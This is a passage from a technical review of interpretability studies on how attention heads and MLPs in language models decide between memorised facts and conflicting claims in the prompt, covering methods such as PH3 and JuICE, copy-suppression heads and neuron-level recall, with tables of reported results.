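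The closest thing to a measurement for PH3 comes from *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that change how models use context. They ran PH3 on six models, pruning heads from lists of memory heads and context heads. One of their tests put an unrelated sentence before the question. For example, the model had to complete "Prince Oscar Bernadotte is a citizen of" after reading that Melbourne is the capital of Jordan. The two don't conflict, so the model should answer as it would without the sentence.

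The table shows the results of pruning heads to increase context use. The middle column gives the share of false sentences that the model followed, and the last column gives the share of answers that an unrelated sentence left unchanged.

| Model | Followed a false sentence | Kept its answer despite an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4% → 99.4% | 81.0% → 44.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 56.5% → 89.7% | 91.5% → 62.4% |
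| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.1% → 99.0% | 80.0% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 31.7% → 42.5% | 86.2% → 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% → 96.3% | 79.0% → 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 25.9% → 84.0% | 84.5% → 54.1% |

After pruning, every model was more likely to follow a false sentence in the prompt and much worse at ignoring an irrelevant one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers after an unrelated sentence fell from 72.6% to 6.0%, so pruning also impaired answers when the prompt didn't contradict the model's memory. The pruned heads may have been needed to recall the fact, or the model may have started copying words from whatever text it had. This is a serious problem for systems that retrieve documents, because some of those documents will be irrelevant.

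A well-chosen prompt sometimes avoided the trade-off. With the best of 12 prompts, the unpruned Qwen2.5-7B followed 97.8% of the false sentences and still kept its answer 81.3% of the time after an unrelated one. But with the best prompt for the instruction-tuned version, the model kept its answer after an unrelated sentence only 35.3% of the time, a worse result than with PH3. Hagström and colleagues' default prompt for this dataset contained no instructions, and they suspect that some methods, including PH3, mainly make up for a poor prompt.

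PH3's gains also disappeared on more realistic text. On Natural Questions, with one passage per question, pruning for context noticeably improved the use of correct passages only in Pythia-6.9B, from 52.7% to 55.9%. The average score across the six models fell by half a point. This is hard to reconcile with the improvement that Jin and colleagues found on the same dataset, though the two tests differ in the number of passages, the scoring and how the researchers tuned the pruning.

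The largest side effect appeared in fact-checking, where the model reads a claim and some evidence and answers "True", "False" or "None". Hagström and colleagues pruned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to rely on memory. When the evidence agreed with the fact-checkers' verdict, pruning reduced the model's accuracy from 87.8% to 3.1%. One example paired the claim that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer with evidence that it reduces the risk. The model answered "False" before pruning and "None" afterwards.

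Their tuning also raises doubts about the labels. For each model and dataset, they searched for the set of heads whose removal gave the best average score across relevant and irrelevant texts. In 7 of 12 cases on the two realistic datasets, the heads they chose to remove to increase context use came from the list of context heads. This may be partly because ignoring irrelevant text also raised the score. But if the labels carried over from short false sentences to real documents, removing context heads should rarely be the best way to make a model use its context.

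## Head roles that reverse when the prompt changes

Hagström and colleagues improved the use of real documents by pruning *context* heads. This would make sense if some heads support answering from memory on one kind of prompt and from context on another.

Li and colleagues tested this possibility by removing the same heads on three kinds of prompt. The clean prompt contains no false claim and stops just before the answer, as in "The name of the capital city of France is". The substitution prompt puts the same sentence, completed with a false city, before the clean prompt. The coherent prompt begins with a passage that names the false city three times and praises it as the heart of France, then asks for the capital.

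### Four heads in Gemma

Most of the analysis used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and countries whose capital it named correctly on the clean prompt. The researchers first zeroed the attention block, the MLP or both in each of 26 layers. Nearly every removal made the memorised answer less likely on clean prompts and more likely on coherent prompts. The effects went both ways on substitution prompts. Removing the attention block made the memorised answer more likely on all three kinds of prompt in only six layers, and removing the MLP did so in only one.

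These results are weak evidence that components change roles. Gemma usually gave the right capital on clean prompts and almost never on coherent ones, so any damage that made the model less certain would make the right capital less likely on clean prompts and more likely on coherent ones.

The results for single heads are harder to explain that way. The table lists the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer on substitution prompts.

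| Head removed | Context answer, substitution | Context answer, coherent | Memorised answer, substitution | Memorised answer, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

On substitution prompts all four behave as memory heads, because the false answer gains when they are gone. On coherent prompts 9.3 and 13.5 behave as context heads. (Li and colleagues use the labels the other way round here and call a head a context head if *removing* it promotes the context answer.)

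A general loss of certainty wouldn't explain why removing head 9.3 made the false answer more likely on substitution prompts, because Gemma already tended to follow the false sentence there. It may contribute to the result on coherent prompts, where the context answer lost 0.17 in probability and the memorised answer gained only 0.09, so about half of the lost probability went to other words.

It is also unclear which difference between the prompts causes the reversal. The coherent prompt is longer, repeats the false city and asks an explicit question, while the substitution prompt only repeats the opening of a sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues found that unrelated text and the wording of the question can each change a model's answers drastically. Adding their unrelated paragraph about plant cells to the substitution prompt would help separate these causes, but Li and colleagues report no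 such control.

A head could also switch from promoting the memorized answer to promoting the one in context while performing the same operation. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to what earlier layers have written into the residual stream. Suppose a head always reads the residual stream at the last "France" and passes on whatever capital is stored there. After a single false sentence, the vector at that position may still contain mostly "Paris". After a passage about Rome as the heart of France, earlier heads may have added "Rome" to it, and the head would then pass on "Rome". A description such as "passes on the capital stored at the country's name" would therefore fit both prompts, while the label "memory head" would fit only the first.

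Four heads in one model, tested on one relation, are too few to establish how common reversals are, and two of the four kept their role. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports similarly mixed evidence on another kind of conflict, caused by corrupted worked examples in the prompt. In Qwen3-4B, two rule-inference tasks shared 10 of the 20 most important late-layer heads that seemed to resolve the conflict, but only 4 of the 20 heads most sensitive to the conflicting evidence. Two random sets of 20 from the model's 1,152 heads would share fewer than one on average, so both kinds of head carry over between tasks to some extent. Removing ten of the late-layer heads chosen on one task also improved performance on the other, by an average of 3.8% across models.

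Roles can also vary within a single response. According to *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), the scores of heads that copy from the prompt rise and fall as the model generates text, so a fixed list of these heads captures only their average behaviour.

### Removals that cancel out

PH3 scores heads one at a time and then removes many of them together. Li and colleagues tested whether the benefits add up. On a small sample of coherent prompts, they ranked Gemma's heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the memorised capital. They then removed the top heads together on the remaining prompts:

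| Heads removed | Probability of the memorised answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Removing ten heads was still better than removing none, but it undid almost half of the gain from removing three.

The researchers' explanation is that removing an early head changes the input to later heads. A later head that had been copying the false city may then start to support the memorised answer, and removing that head too ends this support. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) makes a related criticism of earlier work on memory heads and context heads, which examined each head in isolation.

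The drop from 0.24 to 0.14 could have other causes. Several of the ten heads may each contribute a little to recalling capitals, so the damage accumulates as they are removed. Some may have ranked highly by chance, since the sample was small. The probability of the false city would help to distinguish these explanations, but the published figures cover only the memorised answer. If the false city's probability rose again between three and ten removals, the later removals were restoring the influence of the prompt. If other words gained instead, the model was probably losing its ability to answer.

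### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed a method called *JuICE*, short for "Just Run Twice", to deal with both problems. It avoids heads that change sides, and it measures what each chosen head does before any intervention has disturbed it. To select heads:

1. Take four examples and write each one as a clean, a substitution and a coherent prompt.
2. Scale each head's output up and down by several factors, one head at a time, and record the change in the probability of the wanted answer. Add up the changes separately for each kind of prompt.
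3. Discard any head with a negative total on any of the three kinds. Do this once for scaling up and once for scaling down, which gives two lists.
4. Keep the heads with the highest combined totals on each list, five in the smaller models and ten in the larger ones.

To answer a new prompt:

5. Run the model normally and store the outputs of the selected heads.
6. Run it again on the same prompt, and add a multiple of each stored output to what the head now produces:

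new output = output in the second run + β · stored output from the first run

The researchers use a validation set to choose β, from 0 to 5 for heads that help when scaled up and from 0 to −3 for heads that help when scaled down.

With β = −1, the method subtracts the head's first-run output during the second run. If the head produces the same output again, the two cancel, and the effect is the same as pruning the head. If an earlier intervention has changed the head's output, the difference remains, so a head that has switched from copying "Rome" to recalling "Paris" can still contribute "Paris".

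The selection guarantees consistency only on the prompts it used. A head could keep the same role on all three kinds of prompt and still reverse it on other text, such as a retrieved web page.

### JuICE and PH3 compared

The researchers selected heads using only capital cities, then tested six relations, including athletes' sports and companies' headquarters. They measured how often the model gave the factually correct answer, so a high score after a false passage means the model answered from memory. The table gives average accuracy over the six relations, in percent. The single-run version uses the same heads as JuICE but scales their current outputs in one run.

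| Model and method | Clean | Substitution | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, no intervention | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2B, instruction to use memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-2B, PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2B, single-run version | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-2B, JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B, no intervention | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, instruction to use memory | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
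| LLaMA2-7B, PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, single-run version | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B, JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

JuICE made both models almost as accurate after a false passage as they were without one. In Gemma, it did far better than PH3 on every kind of prompt. PH3 also reduced Gemma's accuracy on clean prompts by 17 points, evidently because it pruned heads needed for recall. On clean questions about books' authors, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 33.3%.

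In LLaMA2-7B, PH3 and JuICE were practically equal on substitution prompts, the kind PH3 was built for. In Olmo-7B, PH3 was slightly ahead on substitution prompts, with 78.4% against 77.5%, and only four points behind on coherent prompts. PH3 barely affected Microsoft's Phi-2, where it scored 0.0% on coherent prompts and JuICE scored 50.2%.

The results for separate relations suggest that PH3's averages on coherent prompts were low because its heads, selected on one relation, worked poorly on others, not because heads changed sides. On coherent prompts about *capitals*, the relation used to select the heads, PH3 got between 88% and 92% in five of the six models despite the long false passage, close to JuICE's 90% to 97%. It did much worse on some other relations. In Gemma it got 0.0% on books' authors, against JuICE's 68.0%, and in LLaMA2-7B it got 12.1% on companies' headquarters, against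 JuICE's 73.6%.

The comparison may also have put PH3 at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues describe pruning only 1 to 15 heads, while the usual 5% would be 51 heads in LLaMA2-7B. If their description is accurate, they tested a much weaker version of PH3. JuICE also changes few heads, but it can amplify a head's output several times over or reverse it, whereas PH3 can only set it to zero.

The single-run version is a fairer test of whether running twice matters. On coherent prompts, the second run added between 3 and 21 points, depending on the model. Without it, the selected heads did worse than PH3 on substitution prompts in three of the six models. Part of JuICE's advantage therefore comes from the second run, and the rest comes from the choice of heads and the stronger scaling.

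Some of JuICE's gains have little to do with conflict. It raised StableLM2-1.6B's accuracy on clean questions about authors from 6.3% to 56.2%. The model must have already stored many of these names, so something else kept it from giving them, perhaps its usual answer format.

JuICE still works reasonably well when the wording changes. With the same heads but prompts that opened with phrases such as "As we all know" or "According to the textbook", average accuracy on substitution prompts fell from 75.3% to 64.5% in Gemma, from 82.5% to 75.7% in LLaMA2-7B and from 84.2% to 70.8% in LLaMA3-8B. Without JuICE, the three models scored between 2% and 4% on these prompts. But all the tested models were base models, and the templates resembled each other much more than real documents do.

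### Steering towards the prompt

For the opposite goal, the researchers selected heads using prompts that require an altered proverb, such as "Better late than early". They then tested on five datasets. Four require similarly unexpected endings, answers or translations. The fifth, NQ-Swap, consists of questions about passages that contradict what the model probably learned.

JuICE had the highest average in all six models, but its lead over PH3 ranged from 15 points in LLaMA2-7B to 1.5 in StableLM2. Its largest gains were on the proverb endings used to select heads, where LLaMA3-8B rose from 24.5% to 75.4%.

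On NQ-Swap, the closest of the five to answering from a retrieved document, context-aware decoding did better than JuICE in three models. In StableLM2 it scored 37.0%, compared with 13.0% for JuICE and 10.4% for the unmodified model. A developer who wants a system to follow its documents therefore has no clear reason to prefer JuICE. Like context-aware decoding, JuICE also needs two runs for each prompt, and someone still has to decide in advance which source the model should answer from.

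### A model in which one head recalls and copies

Li and colleagues also built a transformer small enough to analyse by hand. It has two layers with one head each and no MLPs, and it performs two tasks. In the recall task, the prompt contains a subject such as "France" among irrelevant tokens and ends in a special query token. The model should output the answer it has stored for the subject. In the copying task, the query token occurs twice, and the model should output whatever followed it the first time.

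A conflict prompt combines them. It contains "France" and the query token followed by "Rome", then ends with the query token again. Recall gives "Paris" and copying gives "Rome".

The first head marks every token with the token before it. The second head then performs both tasks, and four numbers determine how:

- C₁ is how strongly it attends to a token that followed the query token, here "Rome".
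- C₂ is how strongly it attends to a subject, here "France".
- C₃ is how strongly it copies an ordinary token that it reads.
- C₄ is how strongly it outputs the stored answer for a subject that it reads.

Attention weights depend on exponentials, so for a prompt of T tokens the scores are approximately

score of Rome = e^C₁ · C₃ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂ + T − 2)

score of Paris = e^C₂ · C₄ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂ + T − 2)

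The denominators are equal, so the model answers "Rome" if e^C₁ · C₃ is greater than e^C₂ · C₄. If C₁ is 2 and the other three numbers are 1, the model answers "Rome", because 7.39 is greater than 2.72. Raising C₂ above 2 would make it answer "Paris". The researchers suggest that these strengths depend on how many training examples the model saw, which would fit the finding that models rely more on memory for common countries.

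Here are the scores for the same numbers and a prompt of ten tokens:

| Intervention | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| First head removed | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Both heads removed | 0 | 0 |
| JuICE on both heads, β = −1 | 0.08 | −0.32 |

Without the first head, no token carries the mark that led the second head to "Rome". The second head still attends to "France", so it switches from copying to recalling, and the model answers "Paris". If someone also removes the second head because it copied "Rome" in the original run, the model can neither copy nor recall an answer, and it guesses at random.

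JuICE stores the second head's original output, 0.15 for Paris and 0.41 for Rome. In the second run, with the first head cancelled, the second head produces 0.23 for Paris and 0.09 for Rome. Subtracting the stored values leaves 0.08 for Paris and −0.32 for Rome, so Paris scores higher.

The example proves that two removals can cancel out even if each one alone improves Paris's position relative to Rome. It doesn't prove that running twice is necessary, because removing only the first head also gives "Paris", and a method that rescored the heads after each removal could stop there. The proof also assumes that PH3 deletes both heads, but PH3 freezes the other heads while it scores one. The first head would get a PH3 score close to zero, because it affects the output only through the second.

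Li and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can produce such a second head, assuming that the first layer already works perfectly, attention is linear and the vectors for different tokens don't overlap. The second head acquires both jobs in a model that has no other head to do either, whereas Gemma has many heads and MLPs and could divide the work among them. The toy model makes it plausible that heads such as 9.3 combine recall and copying, but confirming it would require tracing what those heads read and write.

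### When both answers are in the weights

Pham and colleagues applied JuICE and other interventions to models that had learned two conflicting answers, using prompts that contained no false claim. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second version with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. After further training on these texts, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. The researchers also repeated the experiment with texts about real subjects, half of which had conflicting versions, and used three other models.

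To switch a model from one answer to the other, they replaced some of its internal outputs with those of a copy that had learned only the wanted version. They replaced the outputs of either one whole attention layer, which has 25 or 32 heads in these models, or a similar number of heads (30) from any layers. For each fact, they chose the 30 heads that contributed most to the unwanted answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched.

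| Model | Best layer, invented people | 30 heads, invented people | Best layer, real subjects | 30 heads, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 68.1 | 14.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9 | 80.5 | 42.5 | 52.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5 | 97.8 | 30.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 92.1 | 27.4 | 35.4 |

Choosing heads from across the network worked better in every case, though the advantage was small for Qwen3-4B on real subjects. Both kinds of replacement switched fewer answers about real subjects than about invented people. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because the researchers checked only the first token of an invented name but the full name of a real one. Real facts also appear in many forms in the original training data, which the researchers couldn't control.

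JuICE switched between 84% and 99% of answers about invented people and between 48% and 78% of those about real subjects. These figures are weak evidence for the benefit of running the model twice, because JuICE also changed the heads in a different way from the researchers' other methods. It amplified the heads that contributed most to the *wanted* answer by a factor of five, which raises that answer's score almost automatically. The other methods replaced or removed heads that supported the unwanted answer.

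The experiment gives better evidence than the Gemma table that one head can support both answers on the *same* prompt. More than half of the 30 strongest heads for one answer were also among the 30 strongest for the other. Excluding the shared heads left an average of 7 to 14 for invented people and 5 to 11 for real subjects. Some of the shared heads may raise the score of every university, as the heads that attended to "country" did in Pythia-2.8b, which would contribute to both answers without affecting the choice between them.

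Excluding the shared heads made pruning much more effective on invented people. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing all 30 heads for the unwanted answer switched 43% of answers, while zeroing only the specialised ones switched 84%. In OPT-2.7B, the figure rose from 48% to 99%. Pruning a shared head also removes support for the wanted answer, so pruning fewer heads can work better, as it did in Gemma. On real subjects, however, pruning only the specialised heads worked slightly to considerably worse in all four models.

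The heads in these experiments differed from fact to fact. To look for a fixed set, Pham and colleagues took the heads that ranked among the top contributors for at least half of the invented people or real subjects. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the outputs of 27 such heads switched 47% of answers about invented people, compared with 81% for 30 heads chosen separately for each fact. On real subjects, replacing the fixed set's outputs switched 29% of answers, compared with 53%. In GPT-2 XL, only five heads met the criterion, and replacing their outputs switched less than 5% of answers in either setting.

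A fixed list therefore captures some of the effect in most of these models, but much less than a list tailored to each fact. The researchers acknowledge that their search was coarse and left out the MLPs, and that path patching might still find a shared circuit. Tailoring a list also requires knowing both rival answers in advance, and a developer trying to correct an unknown error would not know them.

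## What the located heads do, and what other parts of the model carry

Yu, Jin, Li and their colleagues all ranked heads by how far they shift the contest between two answers. A head can favour the memorised answer by raising its score or by lowering the false answer's, and lowering the false one takes no knowledge of the fact. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that the strongest memory heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B mostly lower the false answer. (This is a different Jin from the first author of the PH3 study.)

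### Helping the fact by lowering its rival

Each prompt states a false fact, then repeats the sentence without its last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The next word can be "Apple", from memory, or "Google", from the prompt. On 10,000 such prompts built from CounterFact, GPT-2 small favoured the prompt's answer 96% of the time and Pythia-6.9B about 70%.

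The researchers followed both answers through GPT-2 with the logit lens. In early layers, the memorised answer scored highest at the subject ("iPhone"), where the first MLP raised its average logit in the second sentence from 0.90 to 1.93. The false answer scored highest at the position where it appeared. By the late layers, both had reached the last position, and the attention blocks did more than the MLPs to separate them.

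A few heads did most of this. Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 pushed the output strongly toward "Google". The first three are the name movers from Wang and colleagues' circuit, so they copy company names here much as they copied "Mary" there. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together supplied about 70% of the total push toward "Apple".

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the false answer's logit by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head. They attend mainly to "Google", as the copying heads do, whereas a head that recalled the fact would presumably attend to "iPhone" and raise the logit of "Apple". The two heads also give the memorised answer a lower score than the average for their layers.

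To strengthen these two heads, the researchers multiplied their attention weight from the last token to the false answer by five. GPT-2 then favoured the memorised answer on 50% of prompts, up from 4%. In Pythia, the same change to three heads raised the figure from 30% to 50%.

Five was the best of the four factors tested. Removing both heads is a better guide to what they normally contribute. It cut GPT-2's memorised answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, so the two heads normally cause GPT-2 to answer from memory on only three or four prompts in a hundred, but those are most of the prompts that it answers that way.

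### Copy suppression on ordinary text

Head 10.7 was already well known. It and 11.10 are the two negative name movers in the name circuit, where they lower the score of the *right* answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined 10.7 on a large sample of web text similar to GPT-2's training data and found one main function behind both results:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
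2. The head's query matches the predicted word, so the head attends to the place where "love" occurred.
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which gives "war" a better chance.

Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues fed the head a vector for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most. They also gave the head a query representing a predicted token, and in 95.7% of cases the key that matched best was the one for that same token.

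They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect on the model's predictions survived:

share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left) / (change with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%, which is high for one description of one head on ordinary text. However, McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the suppression is strong or weak.

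On the iPhone prompt, then, head 10.7 only has to detect that the model is about to copy "Google". It needs no information about who developed the iPhone. A head can therefore score as a memory head without storing or retrieving any fact.

An invented example shows how to tell the difference. Head A retrieves "Paris" from "France" and always adds 2 to Paris's score. Head S subtracts 2 from the score of any city that the model is about to copy from the prompt. The table gives each head's effect on Paris's lead over Rome.

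| Sentence before the question | Head A | Head S |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Rome. | +2 | +2 |
| (none) | +2 | 0 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +2 | −2 |

The two heads look identical on the conflict prompt. Head S does nothing without the false sentence, and it works against the right answer when the prompt states the true capital. Testing a suspected memory head only on conflict prompts will miss this difference.

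Copy-suppression heads are likely to have low context scores, so PH3 would prune them to make a model follow its prompt. The model should then copy more readily from any text, relevant or not. That would fit the CUB results, in which pruning also made models worse at ignoring unrelated sentences. This explanation is a guess, since it depends on what the pruned heads in those models do.

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in the name task. When researchers remove the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair to this. The two negative heads can also compensate for each other. If 10.7 is missing, the copied word stays prominent and 11.10 suppresses it more, so removing either head alone understates their combined effect.

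### Other prompts and a newer model

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the suppression in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They also found that GPT-2 ranked the right answer first on just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that the model could complete unaided.

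The researchers tried a second format that replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table gives GPT-2's answers before and after they multiplied the same two attention weights by five. They had filtered the prompts again, keeping only those on which the unmodified model gave one of the two answers, so the share of other answers starts at zero.

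| Prompt and intervention | Memorised answer | False answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence, unmodified | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Repeated sentence, heads amplified | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Question, unmodified | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Question, heads amplified | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Rewording the prompt increased memorised answers about as much as amplifying the heads did. On the questions, amplification cut false answers by 46 percentage points, but memorised answers rose by only 14. For the other 32 points, more than 1,300 prompts, the model gave a word that matched neither source. This is what we would expect if the heads suppress the false answer, because lowering the score of "Google" lets the next-ranked word win, and that word may not be "Apple".

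Some of the memorised answers may not have come from memory either. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and most of those named a product that begins with its maker's name, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". With the false company suppressed, GPT-2 could copy "Microsoft" from the product's name. Amplifying the heads made GPT-2 give the memorised answer more often than the false one in those two categories and in a third, internet and telecoms. In every other category it still mostly gave the false answer.

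In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that stood out for favouring the false answer. Switching it off, or amplifying the two heads that most favoured the memorised answer, raised the share of memorised answers only from 15% to 22%. The larger model may spread this function over more heads, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

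### Heads with several functions

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for examining attention heads on ordinary text, and its use on heads from Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified two of these heads using narrow tasks.

One was a "line width" head, which helps the model track line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text it also has two unrelated functions. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does this strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, so "links the two halves of a year" is a slightly inaccurate description. The head also attends from the second piece to the first in long words such as "interpret" + "ability". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that they are different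 operations.

The second was an "answer selection" head, which attends to the correct option of a multiple-choice question and copies its label. None of the text that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. The head also copies content in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers, apparently whenever earlier layers have marked something as relevant to the next word. The researchers guess that these behaviors are all one general function, but they couldn't describe it precisely enough to test.

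Some context heads could well copy whatever earlier layers have marked as relevant. Such a head would copy "Rome" on the France prompt and get a high context score, but the choice of "Rome" would depend on the components that did the marking.

A third head responds to places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city.

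The head doesn't need to store any geography to do this. Before it acts, the vectors for a country and its own cities are already slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (on a scale from −1 to 1). The head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47, while the figure for cities in other countries is about zero. On the France prompt, such a head might attend from "France" in the question back to "Rome" because Rome is not French. A conflict experiment could then label it a memory head or a context head, depending on what it writes, or fail to detect it.

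This function was hard to recognise on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". This looks like noise unless one knows that an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A list of the words a head attends to can therefore mislead if other heads have changed the vectors at those words.

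Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". A few case studies can't establish how rare a match is, and another of their heads, an induction head, fitted its usual description fairly well. But their warning is still relevant to PH3, which scored its heads on a single narrow template about capitals. It also covers more than the reversals that Li and colleagues found between two kinds of conflict, because a head could keep its role on every conflict prompt and still do something unrelated on other text.

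Researchers can at least test whether intervening on these heads damages other abilities. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) ran such a test in vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on heads that favour answers from the image over answers from memory. Stopping these heads from attending to the image left accuracy on a general visual test unchanged, although removing the image altogether reduced accuracy to chance. The paper concludes that the heads attend to the image specifically because it conflicts with memory. The result doesn't establish this, because other heads may supply the same visual information when these can't.

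### Heads that pass the subject to an MLP

Copy suppression weakens the claim that memory heads carry facts, at least for the strongest ones in GPT-2 small. The evidence on how GPT-2 recalls capitals is more favorable to that claim. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, ran path patching on prompts with no conflict between memory and context, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", using 15 countries and 15 templates.

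Heads 9.8 and 10.0 had the largest positive direct effects on the right answer. Both attended mostly to the country's name and copied it into their output. The more either head attended to "France", the more its output pointed towards the word "France", with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. In the logit lens, the country becomes noticeable at the last position in layer 9, and the capital overtakes it in layer 10.

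On this account, heads deliver the subject and late MLPs convert it into the answer. To see what the MLPs do, Lv and colleagues fitted each layer's MLP output as a weighted sum of the outputs of that layer's heads and the incoming residual stream, plus a remainder:

MLP output ≈ remainder + Σₕ wₕ · (output of head *h*) + w · (incoming residual stream)

A positive weight means that the MLP amplifies a head's output, and a negative weight means that it cancels part of that output. In layer 9, head 9.8 got +0.08, while ten of the other eleven heads got negative weights, down to −0.64. The MLP therefore makes 9.8 stand out mostly by weakening the other heads' outputs. In some deep layers, the remainder points towards the capital, as if the MLP applied a function "get capital" to "France". Substituting the fitted outputs for the real ones changed the model's predictions little. However, the fit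 only describes the MLPs' outputs, and the MLPs may compute them in some other way.

Head 9.8 can also do some of the conversion itself. When the researchers passed a country's vector through the head's value and output matrices, the right capital appeared among the top five words. Even the bare token vector, before any MLP had processed it, produced some capitals. By this test, the head at least partly extracts the fact rather than only relaying it. It is active mainly on prompts about countries, somewhat like the geographic head in Pythia-1.4b.

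Head 10.0 has no such ability, and it is active on many tasks. It is also one of the heads that favoured "Google" in Ortu and colleagues' experiment. It counts as a context head on those prompts because it copies the false answer. On Lv and colleagues' prompts it supports recall, because it copies the name of the country whose capital the model needs. The head could be performing the same operation both times, just copying a different word. Pruning it to stop GPT-2 copying false claims might therefore make the model worse at recalling capitals.

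This evidence mainly weakens the claim that heads alone carry memory. Heads bring the subject to the end of the prompt, at least one head can also supply the capital, and MLPs do much of the remaining computation. Lv and colleagues report the same general pattern in larger models, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

### Facts spread over many neurons

An MLP consists of thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to see which ones a fact depends on. A model usually got a fact wrong only after many neurons were changed, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

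The same neuron can contribute to several facts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Recall here resembles the Colosseum example in Pythia-2.8b, where several partial contributions added up to "Italy". Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, also describe the computation as highly distributed. They suggest that this may explain why the place where researchers locate a fact is often not the best place to edit it.

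Neither result rules out memory heads, since a head could still collect what many neurons have written. But with several partial sources for each fact, pruning the heads that read one of them may leave the others intact. The model may also still have the fact after it stops giving the memorised answer. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods for "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

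### Attention that switches off recall

The best evidence on how heads and MLPs interact when memory and context conflict comes from a comparison of names and pictures. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave vision-language models a false sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", then asked about the tower either by name or with a photograph. They kept only items that the model could identify and answer questions about correctly without the false sentence.

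The models answered from memory much more often when given a picture. The table shows the percentage of answers that came from memory in three of the cases where the difference was largest.

| Model and question | Name | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, country of a building | 2.2 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, artist of a work | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, artist of a work | 25.9 | 74.5 |

The difference was small or absent for some questions, such as birth years, and Gemma-3-27B showed little difference on any question.

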